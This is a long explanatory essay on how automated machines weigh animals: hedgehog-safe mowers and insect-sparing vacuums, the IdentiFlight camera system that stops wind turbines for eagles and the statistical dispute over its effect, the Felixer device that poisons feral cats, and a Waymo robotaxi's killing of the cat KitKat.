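A simpler rule would be for the mower to stop for anything warm. It would then need no image recognition and would spare cats, birds and martens as well as hedgehogs, but the owner would have to put up with more interruptions on sunny days.

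LADYBIRD sucks up any insect that its software fails to recognise. The lawn-cleaning robot from the German company Angsa, which Bendel describes in the 2022 review, instead collects only what it recognises as litter. Angsa trained the software on pictures of rubbish, so that it can tell cigarette butts and French fries from leaves, dirt and insects. A beetle that the software has never seen is therefore safe, and nobody has to decide whether beetles are useful or pretty.

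A mower cannot work this way, because the animal is sitting in the grass it has to cut. A vacuum cleaner could, at least in part. Bendel points out that recognising objects would also save dropped jewellery and money. But dust comes in many forms, so a vacuum cleaner that skipped everything it could not identify would leave the floor dirty.

### Who pays for a needless stop

If the car brakes for a plastic bag, it may cause a rear-end collision. If LADYBIRD stops for a piece of pizza, the carpet stays dirty a little longer, and if the mower stops for a warm stone, a strip of lawn stays uncut. On a golf course there may be nobody around to restart the mower, so Bendel recommends that it message the owner instead of beeping.

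A false alarm does so little harm that the mower should stop even when a hedgehog is unlikely. If killing one is as bad as 500 needless stops, the mower should stop whenever the probability of a hedgehog is above 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. But the owner notices every false alarm and may never learn of a miss, particularly if the mower works at night. A manufacturer that responds to complaints will therefore tend to raise the threshold, and more hedgehogs will be killed.

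Steering round the animal would avoid the stop, but a small experiment with a dog suggests that it may frighten the animal more. Zhang and Smith (2026), in *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare*, drove a wheeled robot 18 centimetres high past an 11-month-old shepherd mix that was already afraid of delivery robots. The robot drove straight on in three passes and swung away 60 centimetres from the dog in the other three, a curve chosen because dogs use curved approaches to signal that they mean no harm.

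The dog reacted more strongly to the curved path than to the straight one. On the first straight pass it froze briefly, backed away, and took a treat about 30 seconds after the robot had gone. On the first curved pass it froze for longer, then fled, and took about 37 seconds to recover. On the next two passes it recovered in 12 seconds after the straight path and 22 seconds after the curved one. After that it had lost interest in both.

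Zhang and Smith suspect the problem was how the robot carried out the curve. It could not drive a smooth arc, so it repeatedly stopped, turned and set off again, and the dog could not predict its next move. The curved passes also lasted about two seconds longer. With one dog and six passes, the experiment is too small to separate these explanations, and a smooth curve might have worked. It does show that a manoeuvre designed to be considerate can upset the animal it is for, whereas a mower that stands still with its blades off is at least predictable.

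For LADYBIRD, Bendel considered collecting the insects in a separate container so that the owner could release them outdoors. The robot could then keep working, but he warns that collecting the insects might injure them.

### A drone that keeps its distance

Bendel's nature photography drone is a design study. According to *Toward animal-friendly robots*, it should ignore people, avoid harming birds in flight, and photograph shy animals only from a suitable height. It may fly close to plants, on the assumption that this hardly affects them. In the 2016 paper, Bendel adds that plants can perceive and communicate, according to newer research, so a designer might later have to revise that branch of the decision tree.

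Birds react not only to an aircraft's height but also to its noise, its angle of approach and how unpredictably it flies, according to Germany's nature conservation agency, BfN (2021). RSPCA Australia, an animal welfare charity, advises pilots to launch and land at least 100 metres away and not to fly directly at an animal, because a predator would approach that way. It also advises them to stop if the animals become too disturbed.

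That last piece of advice would make a better rule than a list of shy species in one respect, because it protects nervous individuals of any species. But by the time an animal reacts, the drone has already disturbed it. A list could lead to the same problem, because the drone has to identify the species first. If each pixel covers 3 centimetres of ground from a height of 100 metres, a bird 30 centimetres long is only 10 pixels long in the picture. The drone might have to fly closer to identify the bird, and could disturb it by doing so.

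### What the machines do about people

| Machine | Rule for people | Rule for animals |
|---|---|---|
| Robocar (design) | Emergency stop | Depends on size and rarity; ignores insects |
| LADYBIRD (prototype) | No need to stop | Stops for ladybirds |
| HAPPY HEDGEHOG (prototype) | Pauses, as for anything warm | Pauses for anything warm; long stop for hedgehogs |
| Photography drone (design) | Takes no picture | Avoids flying birds; keeps its distance from shy animals |

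LADYBIRD does not have to stop for people because, as Bendel says, it cannot suck them in. But the mower's blades could injure a child asleep on the lawn. Taken literally, its rule would make the mower pause for the child but make a long stop for a hedgehog. As with Volvo's speed reductions, this difference does not show how much the designers value each. They wrote the rule to protect hedgehogs, and a mower on sale would need a separate rule for people.

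The vacuum cleaner can ignore people because it poses little danger to them, but for the drone, ignoring people means detecting them and leaving them out of its pictures. Bendel excludes them for privacy, since most people object to being photographed secretly. The drone's only category for people is "person", so it cannot rank them. But a drone built to photograph only people could use the same classifier, with the actions at the ends of two branches swapped.

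## Wind turbines that stop for eagles

Bendel's machines remained designs and prototypes. Wind farms in North America, Europe and Australia already use a commercial camera system, IdentiFlight, that can stop a turbine when one of the kinds of bird it is set to protect comes too close. Researchers have searched the ground for carcasses to find out whether it works.

### From camera to rotor

*Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) describes the system at Top of the World, a Wyoming wind farm with 110 turbines. Each camera unit stands on a tower 7 to 10 metres tall. A ring of eight fixed wide-angle cameras detects anything that moves. A stereo camera on a swivelling mount then turns towards the object, estimates its distance and takes ten photographs a second. The unit logs the object's position about once a second, which gives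 a flight path in three dimensions.

If the object is within 1,000 metres, software classifies it as an eagle or not an eagle. *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the software can do this. One compares features such as wingspan, body length and colour with a table. The other uses a neural network trained on pictures of known species. Both give a confidence figure with the classification.

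The stopping rule uses two imaginary cylinders around each turbine. From late August 2018, the inner one at Top of the World had a radius of 150 metres and the outer one 350 metres. The software orders a stop only for a bird it classifies as an eagle with at least 90% confidence. Such a bird always triggers a stop inside the inner cylinder. For a bird between the two cylinders, the software projects its path and orders a stop if the bird would reach the blades within a set time, which was 10 seconds for most of the first year. Birds outside the outer cylinder don't trigger a stop.

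According to Duerr and colleagues, the Wyoming turbines take as little as 20 seconds to slow down, and those at a Californian site take about 60. *Mitigating wildlife collisions with wind turbines* (Kuzovnikova, Whale and colleagues, 2026) gives a golden eagle's flight speed as around 13 metres per second, so an eagle covers 260 metres in 20 seconds and 780 metres in 60. An eagle flying straight at a Wyoming rotor would trigger the stop about 130 metres out, ten seconds away, and arrive while the blades were still slowing. The rule works better for an eagle that circles or drifts towards the turbine.

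Earlier detection would give turbines more time to slow down. Kuzovnikova and colleagues cite a calculation that a large turbine in strong wind had to detect an eagle 1.5 kilometres away to slow its blades in time in 85% of cases. Radar can detect large birds at about 6 kilometres on average, but it is poor at telling species apart. A designer who wants turbines to stop only for eagles therefore needs cameras, which give less warning.

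### Ravens taken for eagles

Duerr and colleagues tested the classifier for a year at the Manzana wind farm in California. The system logged its stop orders for 21 turbines but did not carry them out. Two raptor biologists independently checked the images, and a third settled disagreements. The classifier correctly identified 77% of the eagle images and 85% of the non-eagle images.

Images of other things outnumbered images of eagles by about 13 to 1, so even a modest error rate produced many false alarms. The system issued 850 stop orders for eagles and 5,439 for other things, mainly ravens. In winter, ravens are more than 140 times as common as golden eagles in the deserts of southern California.

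The engineers changed the software during the year. These error rates, worked out from the team's counts, leave out four months when leaking seals had smeared the lenses:

| Version of the software | Eagle images missed | Other images labelled "eagle" |
|---|---|---|
| Measured features only | 9% | 15% |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% |
| Network with a feature-based override | 16% | 23% |
| Upgraded network, no override | 10% | 16% |

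The first neural network was meant to stop the software from mistaking ravens for eagles. It did, but the share of eagle images missed more than tripled. The override lowered that share but caused more false alarms. The final version did slightly worse than the original on both missed eagles and false alarms.

The 90% threshold doesn't show how much the operator values an eagle, because the software's confidence is not a reliable probability. The software was at least 90% confident each time it ordered a stop at Manzana, but only about 14% of those orders were for eagles. If its confidence were accurate, the formula for braking thresholds would imply that the operator considers missing an eagle only a ninth as bad as a needless stop, which would be a strange view for anyone who had bought the system to save eagles.

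Most of the stops for real eagles would also have been unnecessary. Of those 850 orders, 764 were for eagles that stayed more than 100 metres from the area swept by the blades, and only 13 were for eagles that entered it. Among the objects wrongly labelled as eagles, 298 entered it. If the turbines had actually stopped, the system would have protected far more misidentified ravens than eagles. A better classifier would save electricity but remove this accidental protection for ravens.

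### Counting carcasses in Wyoming

McClure's team tested whether actually stopping turbines saves eagles. They compared deaths at Top of the World before and after the cameras went up, and used Campbell Hill, a wind farm about 15 kilometres away without the cameras, as a control. Duke Energy ran both sites. A shortage of prey could have reduced deaths at both, so a fall only at Top of the World would suggest that the cameras were responsible.

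The team published its first results in 2021. Eagle deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at Campbell Hill, according to *Research shows IdentiFlight camera technology greatly reduces wind turbine eagle fatalities*, a summary by The Peregrine Fund, the conservation organisation where most of the team worked. The team assumed that without cameras, deaths at Top of the World would also have risen by 113%, to 2.13 times their earlier level. They fell to 0.37 times their earlier level, which is about 82% lower than the assumed figure. The team gave a range of 75% to 89% for this reduction.

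McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022) redid the analysis in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* after other researchers suggested improvements. They used only the 66 turbines of the same model at each site, left out the year of installation and added data from 2020. Technicians usually searched under the turbines every 30 days, though less often at the control site in the later period. The team corrected for carcasses the technicians had probably missed.

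| | Carcasses found, August 2014 to July 2018 | Carcasses found, August 2019 to December 2020 | Estimated deaths per year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the World (cameras) | 18 | 2 | 4.48 → 1.54 |
| Campbell Hill (no cameras) | 7 | 4 | 1.84 → 3.92 |

The new estimate, an 85% reduction, was close to the old one, but its margin of error now ran from 12% to 100%. The team accepted that its original margin had been too narrow.

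### Why the statisticians disagree

Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, attacked the 2021 paper. Their own estimate was a 50% reduction, with a margin that ran from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase. On those figures the cameras might have saved most of the eagles, or deaths might have more than doubled. (The two critics had also helped write the software that McClure's team used for its 2022 analysis.)

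Their main objection is that one year of data after the change is too little. In the 2022 counts, searchers found two carcasses at Top of the World in the later period, compared with about six expected at the earlier rate. If deaths occur at random and average six, a count of two or fewer happens by chance about 6% of the time. Deaths vary more than that because some years have more eagles or more prey, so a count that low would happen by chance more often.

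The critics also object to how the team used the control site, Campbell Hill. Its earlier rate would have produced two or three carcasses in the later period, and searchers found four. That difference could easily be chance, but the team's method assumes the same rise would have happened at Top of the World without the cameras, which makes the cameras look more effective. Without the control site, the estimated fall in the 2022 table is 66% instead of 85%.

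Finally, Huso and Dalthorp asked why the 2021 analysis had left out 7 of 42 reported eagle deaths. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2023), in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations*, replied that those carcasses lay outside the search areas or were found by chance. *Incidental eagle carcass detection can contribute to fatality estimation* reports that more than half of the eagles recorded dead at American wind farms between 1997 and 2012 were found outside formal searches. Leaving out such finds is reasonable if the same rule applies before and after the turbines began stopping for eagles, because the correction for missed carcasses comes from the formal searches.

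The reply also accuses the critics of ignoring the control site, and says that their method supports the case for the cameras once the control data and the team's original dates are restored. Neither side has a good way to deal with the small number of carcasses. A control site with four carcasses is weak evidence of what would have happened without cameras, but discarding it means assuming that nothing else changed in Wyoming. The cameras probably saved some eagles, but nobody can tell from these data whether they prevented a fifth of the deaths or nearly all of them.

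McClure and colleagues report in their paper on rotor-swept zones that Duke began using human observers to order stops at Top of the World in 2014, and moved to cameras in 2018 and 2019. The "before" period therefore seems to include stops ordered by people. If so, the study compares cameras with human spotters, and the cameras' benefit over no protection could be larger than it found. Human observers at 13 wind farms in southern Spain had already halved griffon vulture deaths.

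Huso and Dalthorp wanted several more years of data from several places. The 2026 review by Kuzovnikova and colleagues provides some of this. In the studies it covers, cameras reduced collisions of large birds by 66% on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. That average combines different sites and systems, so it cannot establish what happened in Wyoming, but it makes a real effect there more plausible. Kuzovnikova and colleagues found independent tests for fewer than half of the 52 methods they examined for protecting birds and bats.

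### The price of an avoided death

Each stop reduces the amount of electricity generated. Kuzovnikova and colleagues note a general lack of data on the size of this loss, but the Manzana test allows an estimate. The logged stop orders totaled 355 hours across 21 turbines, or about 0.2% of the turbines' combined hours in a year.

A rough price per eagle for Top of the World needs several assumptions. In 11 months the system recorded 23,625 flights that met the conditions for a stop. Suppose that each stopped one turbine for 3.4 minutes, the average at Manzana. The average turbine at the site has a capacity of 1.82 megawatts. Assume that it would otherwise have run at 40% of capacity and that electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. The lost electricity is then worth

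23,625 × (3.4 ÷ 60) × 1.82 × 0.4 × $40 = about $39,000.

The cameras cost much more. BirdGuides' *Smart cameras that pause wind turbines reduce eagle deaths* gives £110,000 for installation and about £6,000 a year for maintenance. If these are prices per tower, a tower lasts 20 years and a pound is worth $1.35, the 47 towers cost about $730,000 a year.

| Eagle deaths avoided per year (assumed) | Price per eagle, electricity only | Price per eagle, with cameras |
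|---|---|---|
| 1 | $39,000 | $769,000 |
| 3 | $13,000 | $256,000 |
| 5 | $7,800 | $154,000 |

McClure's team estimated that yearly deaths at the 66 turbines fell by roughly three, or five relative to the control site. The cameras also covered 44 other turbines, so the true reduction could be larger. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out wear on the machinery and the time a rotor needs to get back up to speed, and some of the towers were not yet working during those 11 months.

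The statistical dispute therefore matters most before anyone buys the cameras. Once the cameras are installed, each stop costs about $1.65 in lost electricity. If the operator has to pay $29,623 for each dead eagle, as one American company agreed to do in 2022, a stop pays for itself if it has at least a 1 in 18,000 chance of saving an eagle.

At Top of the World, 29.5% of the eagles that came within 150 metres of a turbine then entered the area swept by its blades, but the share ranged from 19% at the safest turbine to 45% at the riskiest. McClure and colleagues suggest stopping the riskier turbines earlier and letting birds come closer to the safer ones before stopping them, which would lose less electricity without reducing protection.

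Not building the turbines is far more expensive. In *The Tradeoff Between Wildlife Conservation and Renewable Energy*, O'Brien and Hagerty (2023) estimate that after federal prosecutors began to enforce eagle protection against wind companies in 2013, windy counties with many golden eagles added less wind power than similar counties with few. They value the missing wind power at $57 million to $144 million a year and estimate that the turbines would have killed about eight golden eagles a year, which comes to $7 million to $18 million per eagle. They acknowledge that the cost is lower if companies built some of the turbines elsewhere.

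### The bird, the species or the fine

The system at Top of the World stops turbines for golden eagles but gives no weight to ravens. Concern for individual birds would not explain this difference, because a blade presumably hurts a raven as much as an eagle. A system based on that concern would stop for any bird on course for the blades, or at least for any flock large enough to justify the lost electricity.

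Rarity only partly explains why turbines stop for eagles. Golden eagles are much scarcer than ravens, and large birds of prey breed slowly, so a population takes longer to replace each adult. But conservationists class the golden eagle as a species of least concern, and its numbers in the United States have been stable for about 20 years. Federal permit rules suggest that regulators care more about the population than the individual bird. A wind company that applies for a permit to kill eagles must prevent 1.2 deaths elsewhere for each one it causes, usually by making power lines safer.

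Legal liability fits the history best. Congress passed the eagle protection act in 1940, but no wind company faced prosecution until November 2013, when Duke Energy had to pay $1 million in fines and about $8 million for protective measures over the deaths of 14 golden eagles and other protected birds. Duke began using human spotters at Top of the World the following year, when killing eagles had become expensive but the birds were no rarer or more sensitive to pain than before.

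The fines exist because legislators decided that eagles deserve protection, so the rule is not arbitrary. A company that responds to the fines is acting on a public judgement, even if it has no view of its own about birds. That judgement differs from place to place, and the protected species can change without any change to the cameras and cylinders. *How well does IdentiFlight protect the red kite (Milvus milvus)?* (Greule, Reers and Reichenbach, 2021) reports a test in Germany of the same system on a different bird of prey.

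Liability would be a worse guide to weights for people. American courts often base damages for a death partly on the victim's lost earnings. A carmaker that set its weights by the damages it expected to pay for each death would therefore protect a surgeon more than a cleaner, even if nobody at the company had decided that surgeons matter more.

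## A device that identifies cats and poisons them

The cameras at Top of the World use classification to protect eagles, while the Felixer, an Australian conservation device, uses it to kill feral cats and foxes. The Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track or fence and measures whatever walks past. If its software classifies an animal as a feral cat or a fox, the box sprays poison onto the animal's fur, and the animal licks it off while grooming.

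Cats prefer live prey and often ignore poisoned bait, and trapping and shooting take many hours of work. The ecologist John Read founded Thylation, the company that developed the Felixer, to offer another method. He also co-wrote the reports of the device's four main trials. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) discloses his role and his colleague Katherine Moseby's shares in the company, and states that neither of them collected or analysed the data on the device for that paper.

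### Shape, gait and camera images

Early Felixers point four laser beams across the animal's path. Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019) explain in *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* that the beams measure the animal's height, length and speed, and the gap under its belly. A target has to be between 23 and 46 centimetres tall and move at the pace of a walking cat. The height limit excludes people and standing kangaroos. The gap under the belly excludes wombats and possums, which can be as big as a cat but have shorter legs. The speed requirement usually excludes hopping wallabies, which move too fast, and grazing kangaroos, which move too slowly.

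These measurements worked well in the desert, where few other animals have a cat's build and walk. Elsewhere, Felixers fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs, as the anthropologist Reardon-Smith (2025) reports in *The bush turkey among the cats*. The makers then added a camera and image recognition software.

Newer units use the camera and the lasers together. As with Bendel's hedgehog mower, adding a second check makes the device miss more of the animals it is meant to detect, but misses matter less here because an animal that fails a check is not poisoned.

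### Cats killed and animals wrongly selected

Read and colleagues placed four devices at each of five sites in South Australia, mostly in a photo-only mode that records what the device would have sprayed. The devices selected 82% of 66 passing cats and all five foxes. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) describes a later test of whether armed devices reduce the number of cats, using 20 devices in a fenced paddock of 26 square kilometres in the same state. In 41 days, cats walked past 43 times and the devices sprayed them 33 times. The estimated number of cats in the paddock fell by about 65%, from about 48 to 17. Cat activity in a neighbouring paddock without devices did not fall.

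The devices did not spray during any of the 1,024 other passes, but this record is weakened because 201 of the passes were vehicles and the team could not identify another 246. Birds made 358 of the passes, most of them at two devices where birds repeatedly stood in front of the sensors. But burrowing bettongs, which are small marsupials, passed 165 times and were never sprayed.

The fence also made the task easier because it kept new cats out. Pedler and colleagues ran up to nine devices for 30 months in Sturt National Park, New South Wales, where the main test area was only partly closed off. The devices sprayed cats on 292 of 1,144 passes (26%). Over the final year, monitoring cameras in that area recorded 19 cats per 100 nights, compared with 46 in the open park next door. The two areas differed in other ways, so the team could not say how much of the gap was due to the Felixers.

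About 16,300 other animals and objects passed the devices at Sturt, and the devices wrongly sprayed 11 of them: nine kangaroos, a bilby (a rabbit-sized marsupial) and a tumbleweed in a dust storm. All nine kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours.

Tasmania has native carnivores about the size of a cat. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, tested the laser version there without poison. These are some results from the two photo-only studies:

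| Animal | Passes | Share wrongly selected | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% | Rickards and colleagues |
| Poultry | 62 | 17.7% | Read and colleagues |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12.0% | Rickards and colleagues |
| Tammar wallaby | 218 | 9.6% | Read and colleagues |
| Dog | 25 | 8.0% | Read and colleagues |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% | Rickards and colleagues |
| Person | 269 | 0% | Read and colleagues |

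Most of the wallaby errors came from one device whose lowest beam hit a rock. The devil is a more serious problem, because it is endangered and resembles a cat in size, shape and gait. The quoll weighs about as much as a cat, but it has shorter legs and usually runs with its feet bunched together or stretched apart. In Tasmania the devices selected only 48% of cats. Where devils and cats pass equally often, about a third of the sprays would therefore hit a devil:

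23.1 ÷ (23.1 + 48.1) = 32%.

### When a false alarm kills

For a wind turbine, a needless stop is cheap and a miss may kill an eagle. With the Felixer the costs are the other way round. A false alarm may kill a protected animal, and a miss lets a cat walk away. (Weapons software that selects human targets has the same reversal.)

The formula for braking thresholds still applies. Suppose spraying a protected animal is 50 times as bad as letting a cat go. The device should then spray only if the probability of a cat is at least

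wrong spray ÷ (wrong spray + miss) = 50 ÷ 51, or about 98%.

With the same ratio the other way round, the car brakes at about 2%.

At Sturt, other animals and objects outnumbered cats by about 14 to 1, much as ravens and other things outnumbered eagles in California. If the Felixers there had had the 16% false alarm rate of the final eagle software, they would have fired at the wrong thing about 2,600 times.

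Greater caution means more misses. Pedler and colleagues compared the device's settings:

| Setting | Share of cat passes sprayed | Share of kangaroo passes sprayed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, strict | 20–23% | 0.41% |
| Lasers, standard | 40–43% | 2.25% |
| With AI camera | 44% | 0% |

The camera version made no mistakes, but it ran for only 601 of the trial's 4,642 device-nights.

The state's parks service allowed only the strict setting for the first two years. Cats and kangaroos passed about equally often, so the standard setting would have sprayed roughly 11 more cats for each extra kangaroo. The service therefore acted as if spraying one kangaroo were worse than letting 11 cats go. The ratio is rough because it is based on nine kangaroos, and the service may also have wanted to be careful with a new device. But Pedler and colleagues think a single spray is unlikely to have harmed a kangaroo,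 which makes the weight the service gave to sparing them more striking.

A miss is also easier to correct. In the paddock trial, at least three cats that the devices had missed triggered one on a later pass. If a cat had a 25% chance of being sprayed on each pass, only about 6% of cats would survive ten passes. But some cats are harder to hit. One small cat that got into a fenced reserve at Sturt passed a device six times before the seventh pass killed it. Another heard a device fire without releasing any poison, and no Felixer photographed it during the next nine months of tracking.

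Missing a cat still harms other animals. Manda Page says in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that a feral cat kills about two animals a day. At that rate, a cat that avoids the device for a month may kill about 60 animals, some of them from the species the device is meant to protect.

### Checks before arming

*Feral cat management tool*, a web page from Australia's national programme on feral cats and foxes, sets out the main safeguards. Only trained and authorised people may arm a Felixer. They must put up signs and tell the neighbours. They must also run the device in photo-only mode for at least two weeks first, and must not arm it if it wrongly selects more than 0.5% of non-target animals in that time.

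Two weeks is too short to measure such a low error rate with one device. At the rate in the paddock trial, a device would record about 17 non-target passes in that time. A Felixer that was wrong 5% of the time, ten times the limit, would still have a 42% chance of making no mistakes in those passes. Reardon-Smith reports that in practice, rangers generally wait several months and train the software for each new site. One national parks employee complained that "no one wants to train the algorithm", though everyone wants its output.

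A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one species. Suppose a device in Tasmania records 1,000 birds and ten devils, and wrongly selects two of the devils. Its overall error rate is 0.2%, which is within the limit, although it would have sprayed one devil in five. A separate limit for each vulnerable species would prevent this.

The three mainland trials recorded people passing the devices 572 times, and no device selected a person. The lasers did misidentify a dog and some kangaroos that were crouching, so they might also misidentify a crawling toddler. Read and colleagues consider the risk to people negligible, because the devices stand in remote places and a child would have to lick off several sprays to be at risk of dying.

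### Pets that look like feral cats

Pet and feral cats belong to the same species, and neither shape, gait nor a photograph shows whether a cat has an owner. Read and colleagues therefore put armed devices at least 5 kilometres from any home. Small dogs are also at risk, as one of the two dogs that the device wrongly selected was a pug. In *Using Felixers on Birriliburu* (2023), the Birriliburu Rangers report that three devices on Indigenous land in Western Australia selected five of 12 cats and four of eight foxes. The rangers warn that little *tjarntu* (dogs) would also be targets near town.

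A pet can also wear a Bluetooth tag that switches off any Felixer nearby. The device spares other animals unless it identifies them as a cat or a fox, but it sprays a cat unless the cat wears a tag, so a lost pet without one is treated as feral. A tag shows that someone values the cat, but it doesn't affect how much the cat can suffer.

The Victorian Government says that cat control on specified public land is highly unlikely to affect owned cats. That is plausible in remote country, but the government also notes that pet cats may legally roam in many parts of the state, so whether it is true depends on where officials allow the devices.

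### New approvals and trials

The national regulator had approved the Felixer by February 2023, and Victoria approved it in November 2025. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that senior managers of public land must apply for a permit to use the device, and may use it only against feral cats on specified land.

Western Australia's conservation department (DBCA) tested more devices, now with AI cameras, for just over a year across 2025 and 2026. Page, whose organisation supported the trial, says cat activity fell, but researchers are still analysing the data. An earlier trial there, from 2020 to 2023, reduced cat activity by up to 49% over 15 weeks. The DBCA concluded that the devices have to stay in place for a long time because new cats may quickly move in.

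Another team in the state is tracking eight cats with GPS collars on the south coast to learn how they react to the devices (NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub, *Evaluating the effectiveness of Felixer™ devices to control feral cats and foxes*, 2025).

### Killing some animals to save others

The first argument for the Felixer is that cats contribute to extinctions. Page writes that they were a significant factor in 27 of the 47 extinctions of Australian mammals, birds and reptiles. At two kills a day, one cat kills about 730 animals a year, and the 33 cats sprayed in the paddock trial would have killed about 24,000. Even someone who gives a small marsupial a hundredth of a cat's moral weight could therefore accept killing the cats to save their prey.

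That calculation assumes that no other cat replaces the dead one and that the prey would otherwise have lived. Page warns that neighbouring cats or foxes may move in, and some of the prey are introduced species such as rabbits. The trials counted cats but did not count the native animals that survived because of the devices. Reardon-Smith notes that removing every cat from a fenced area clearly helps native species, but the benefits are less clear where control leaves many cats alive.

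Another problem with counting prey is that it might also justify poisoning quolls, which kill small animals too. Yet conservationists tested the Felixer in Tasmania partly to make sure that it spares quolls. They can reply that Australian prey species evolved alongside quolls and can survive their hunting. This is a good reason to treat cats and quolls differently, but it depends on valuing species rather than individual animals, since a bettong suffers no less when a quoll kills it than when a cat does.

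Opponents object to how the cats die. Georgie Purcell, a member of Victoria's upper house, told the state's parliament in 2023 that the poison kills slowly and painfully. In the parliament's *Cat management* (2025), Purcell calls the Felixers "cruel devices" and asks the environment minister to revoke their use.

Read and colleagues say they chose a poison that saps a cat's energy without apparent pain. They filmed two penned cats, which lay down, stopped moving within six hours and died within ten, showing no outward distress. At Sturt, four cats with tracking collars stopped moving between 1.5 and 7 hours after the device sprayed them. This evidence is thin, since a motionless cat may still be suffering. Rickards and colleagues list seizures and retching among the possible effects on native animals that survive a smaller dose.

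A leghold trap can be worse than poison, because it may injure an animal and hold it until somebody arrives. A well-aimed bullet is quicker than poison, and shooting was no more expensive at Sturt, where Felixers cost 274 to 597 Australian dollars per cat sprayed and a professional shooter cost 299 to 571 dollars per cat killed. The case for using the device instead of a shooter therefore depends on its other advantages, such as working every night in all weather.

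A shooter can also look for a collar before firing. The Felixer's operators choose the site, the setting and the months of use, but nobody decides about the individual cat. Reardon-Smith argues that the rangers' constant adjustments keep people involved. The adjustments give people control over which kinds of animal the device selects, but a ranger who looks at the photographs afterwards cannot save a cat that the device has already sprayed. According to the Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group, routine use in that state does not require animal ethics approval, although the researchers who tested the device needed it.

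Poisoned bait involves no decision about the individual animal either, and it is less selective. In a study at Sturt, birds carried off 57.5% of the bait meant for foxes and wild dogs, which took none. Cage traps let a person decide about each animal, because whoever opens the trap can release a pet. The Landscape South Australia article *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* mentions a landowner on Kangaroo Island who caught seven cats with four cage traps in 11 nights.

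Trapping and shooting just outside the reserve where Moseby's team ran the paddock trial took about 800 hours for 72 cats, or 11 hours per cat. Installing the 20 Felixers took 18 hours, or about half an hour per cat sprayed, excluding maintenance. Maintenance was a large part of the work at Sturt, where every device went back to the manufacturer at least once.

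## Robotaxis and pets

A robotaxi has an automated driving system, hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Tesla carry passengers in American cities with nobody at the wheel, on streets where cats and dogs roam. The Felixer's makers explain which animals the device targets and how it identifies them, but there is no comparable public account of what a Waymo or a Tesla does when it encounters a cat. The evidence comes from crash reports, a shop's security camera and remarks by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

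### The death of KitKat

KitKat was a tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. At about 11.40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped near the shop to pick up passengers. Companies that run automated cars must report certain crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what happened next.

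While the passengers were boarding, the cat walked off the pavement and sat in the road, partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car and seemed to reach for him. The cat moved further under the car, and the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement. The car then pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit the cat. According to the report, the car was travelling at 5 mph (8 km/h). KitKat died soon afterwards.

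In its first public statement, three days after the death, Waymo said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site. Two witnesses told the site that the cat had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds. In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released his security footage. Mission Local reported that it shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off.

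A reader of Waymo's statement would think that the car had no time to react, though "darted" might describe the cat's last move, away from the pedestrian's hand. Waymo's spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, said in The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that the company had left out the pedestrian to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. That doesn't explain why the statement also left out the 25 seconds. Waymo had watched the car's recording shortly after the death. In November, before the shop's video came out, it filed a report with NHTSA that was more accurate than its press statement and described the sitting cat and the pedestrian reaching for it.

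### What would have saved the cat

The car's sensors probably registered KitKat as he walked up. Waymo says its cars have no blind spots around them, and its report traces his path in detail. But the report doesn't show that the software labelled him as a cat, because an employee could have noticed him later in a recording. Once he was underneath, the car could not detect him, because Waymo's cars have no sensors on their undersides.

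Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that these cars have no memory and lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. This is probably too sweeping, because tracking software commonly keeps estimating for a while the position of a hidden object, such as a cyclist who passes behind a van. Waymo has not explained how long its software remembers an animal under the car. Memory could have saved KitKat without any new sensor. If the car has no blind spots around it, a cat cannot leave without being detected, so a cat that has gone under and not come out is still there.

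The pedestrian kneeling and peering under the car was another sign that something might be wrong. Barna said that the car pulled away once she had moved out of its path, which suggests that the software treated her only as an obstacle. Matthew Wansley, a law professor specialising in automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars can interpret a police officer's hand signals, but that this car probably could not tell that her crouching might signal a problem.

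The pedestrian, Meg Brigman, believes a human driver would have stopped and asked whether everything was all right. She may well be right. A human driver could not have seen a cat under the car either, and the bonnet might have hidden one at the front corner, but it would hardly have hidden a kneeling woman. Brigman also had no quick way to raise the alarm, and she wondered whether to hit one of the cameras or scream. Passengers can tap a button to reach Waymo's staff, but somebody outside has to scan a code on the car that leads to a web page with contact details.

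Zeidan and Brigman want Waymo to fit sensors under its cars, and a proposal at the United Nations also concerns animals under vehicles. A cheaper measure is to wait, since a car at the kerb endangers nobody behind it by staying put for another half-minute. If killing a cat is as bad as 1,000 such waits, the formula for braking thresholds implies that the car should stay whenever the probability of a cat underneath is above

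1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Anyone who had watched KitKat go under the car would have estimated a far higher probability than that. But a threshold has no effect if the software drops the cat from its calculations as soon as he is out of sight.

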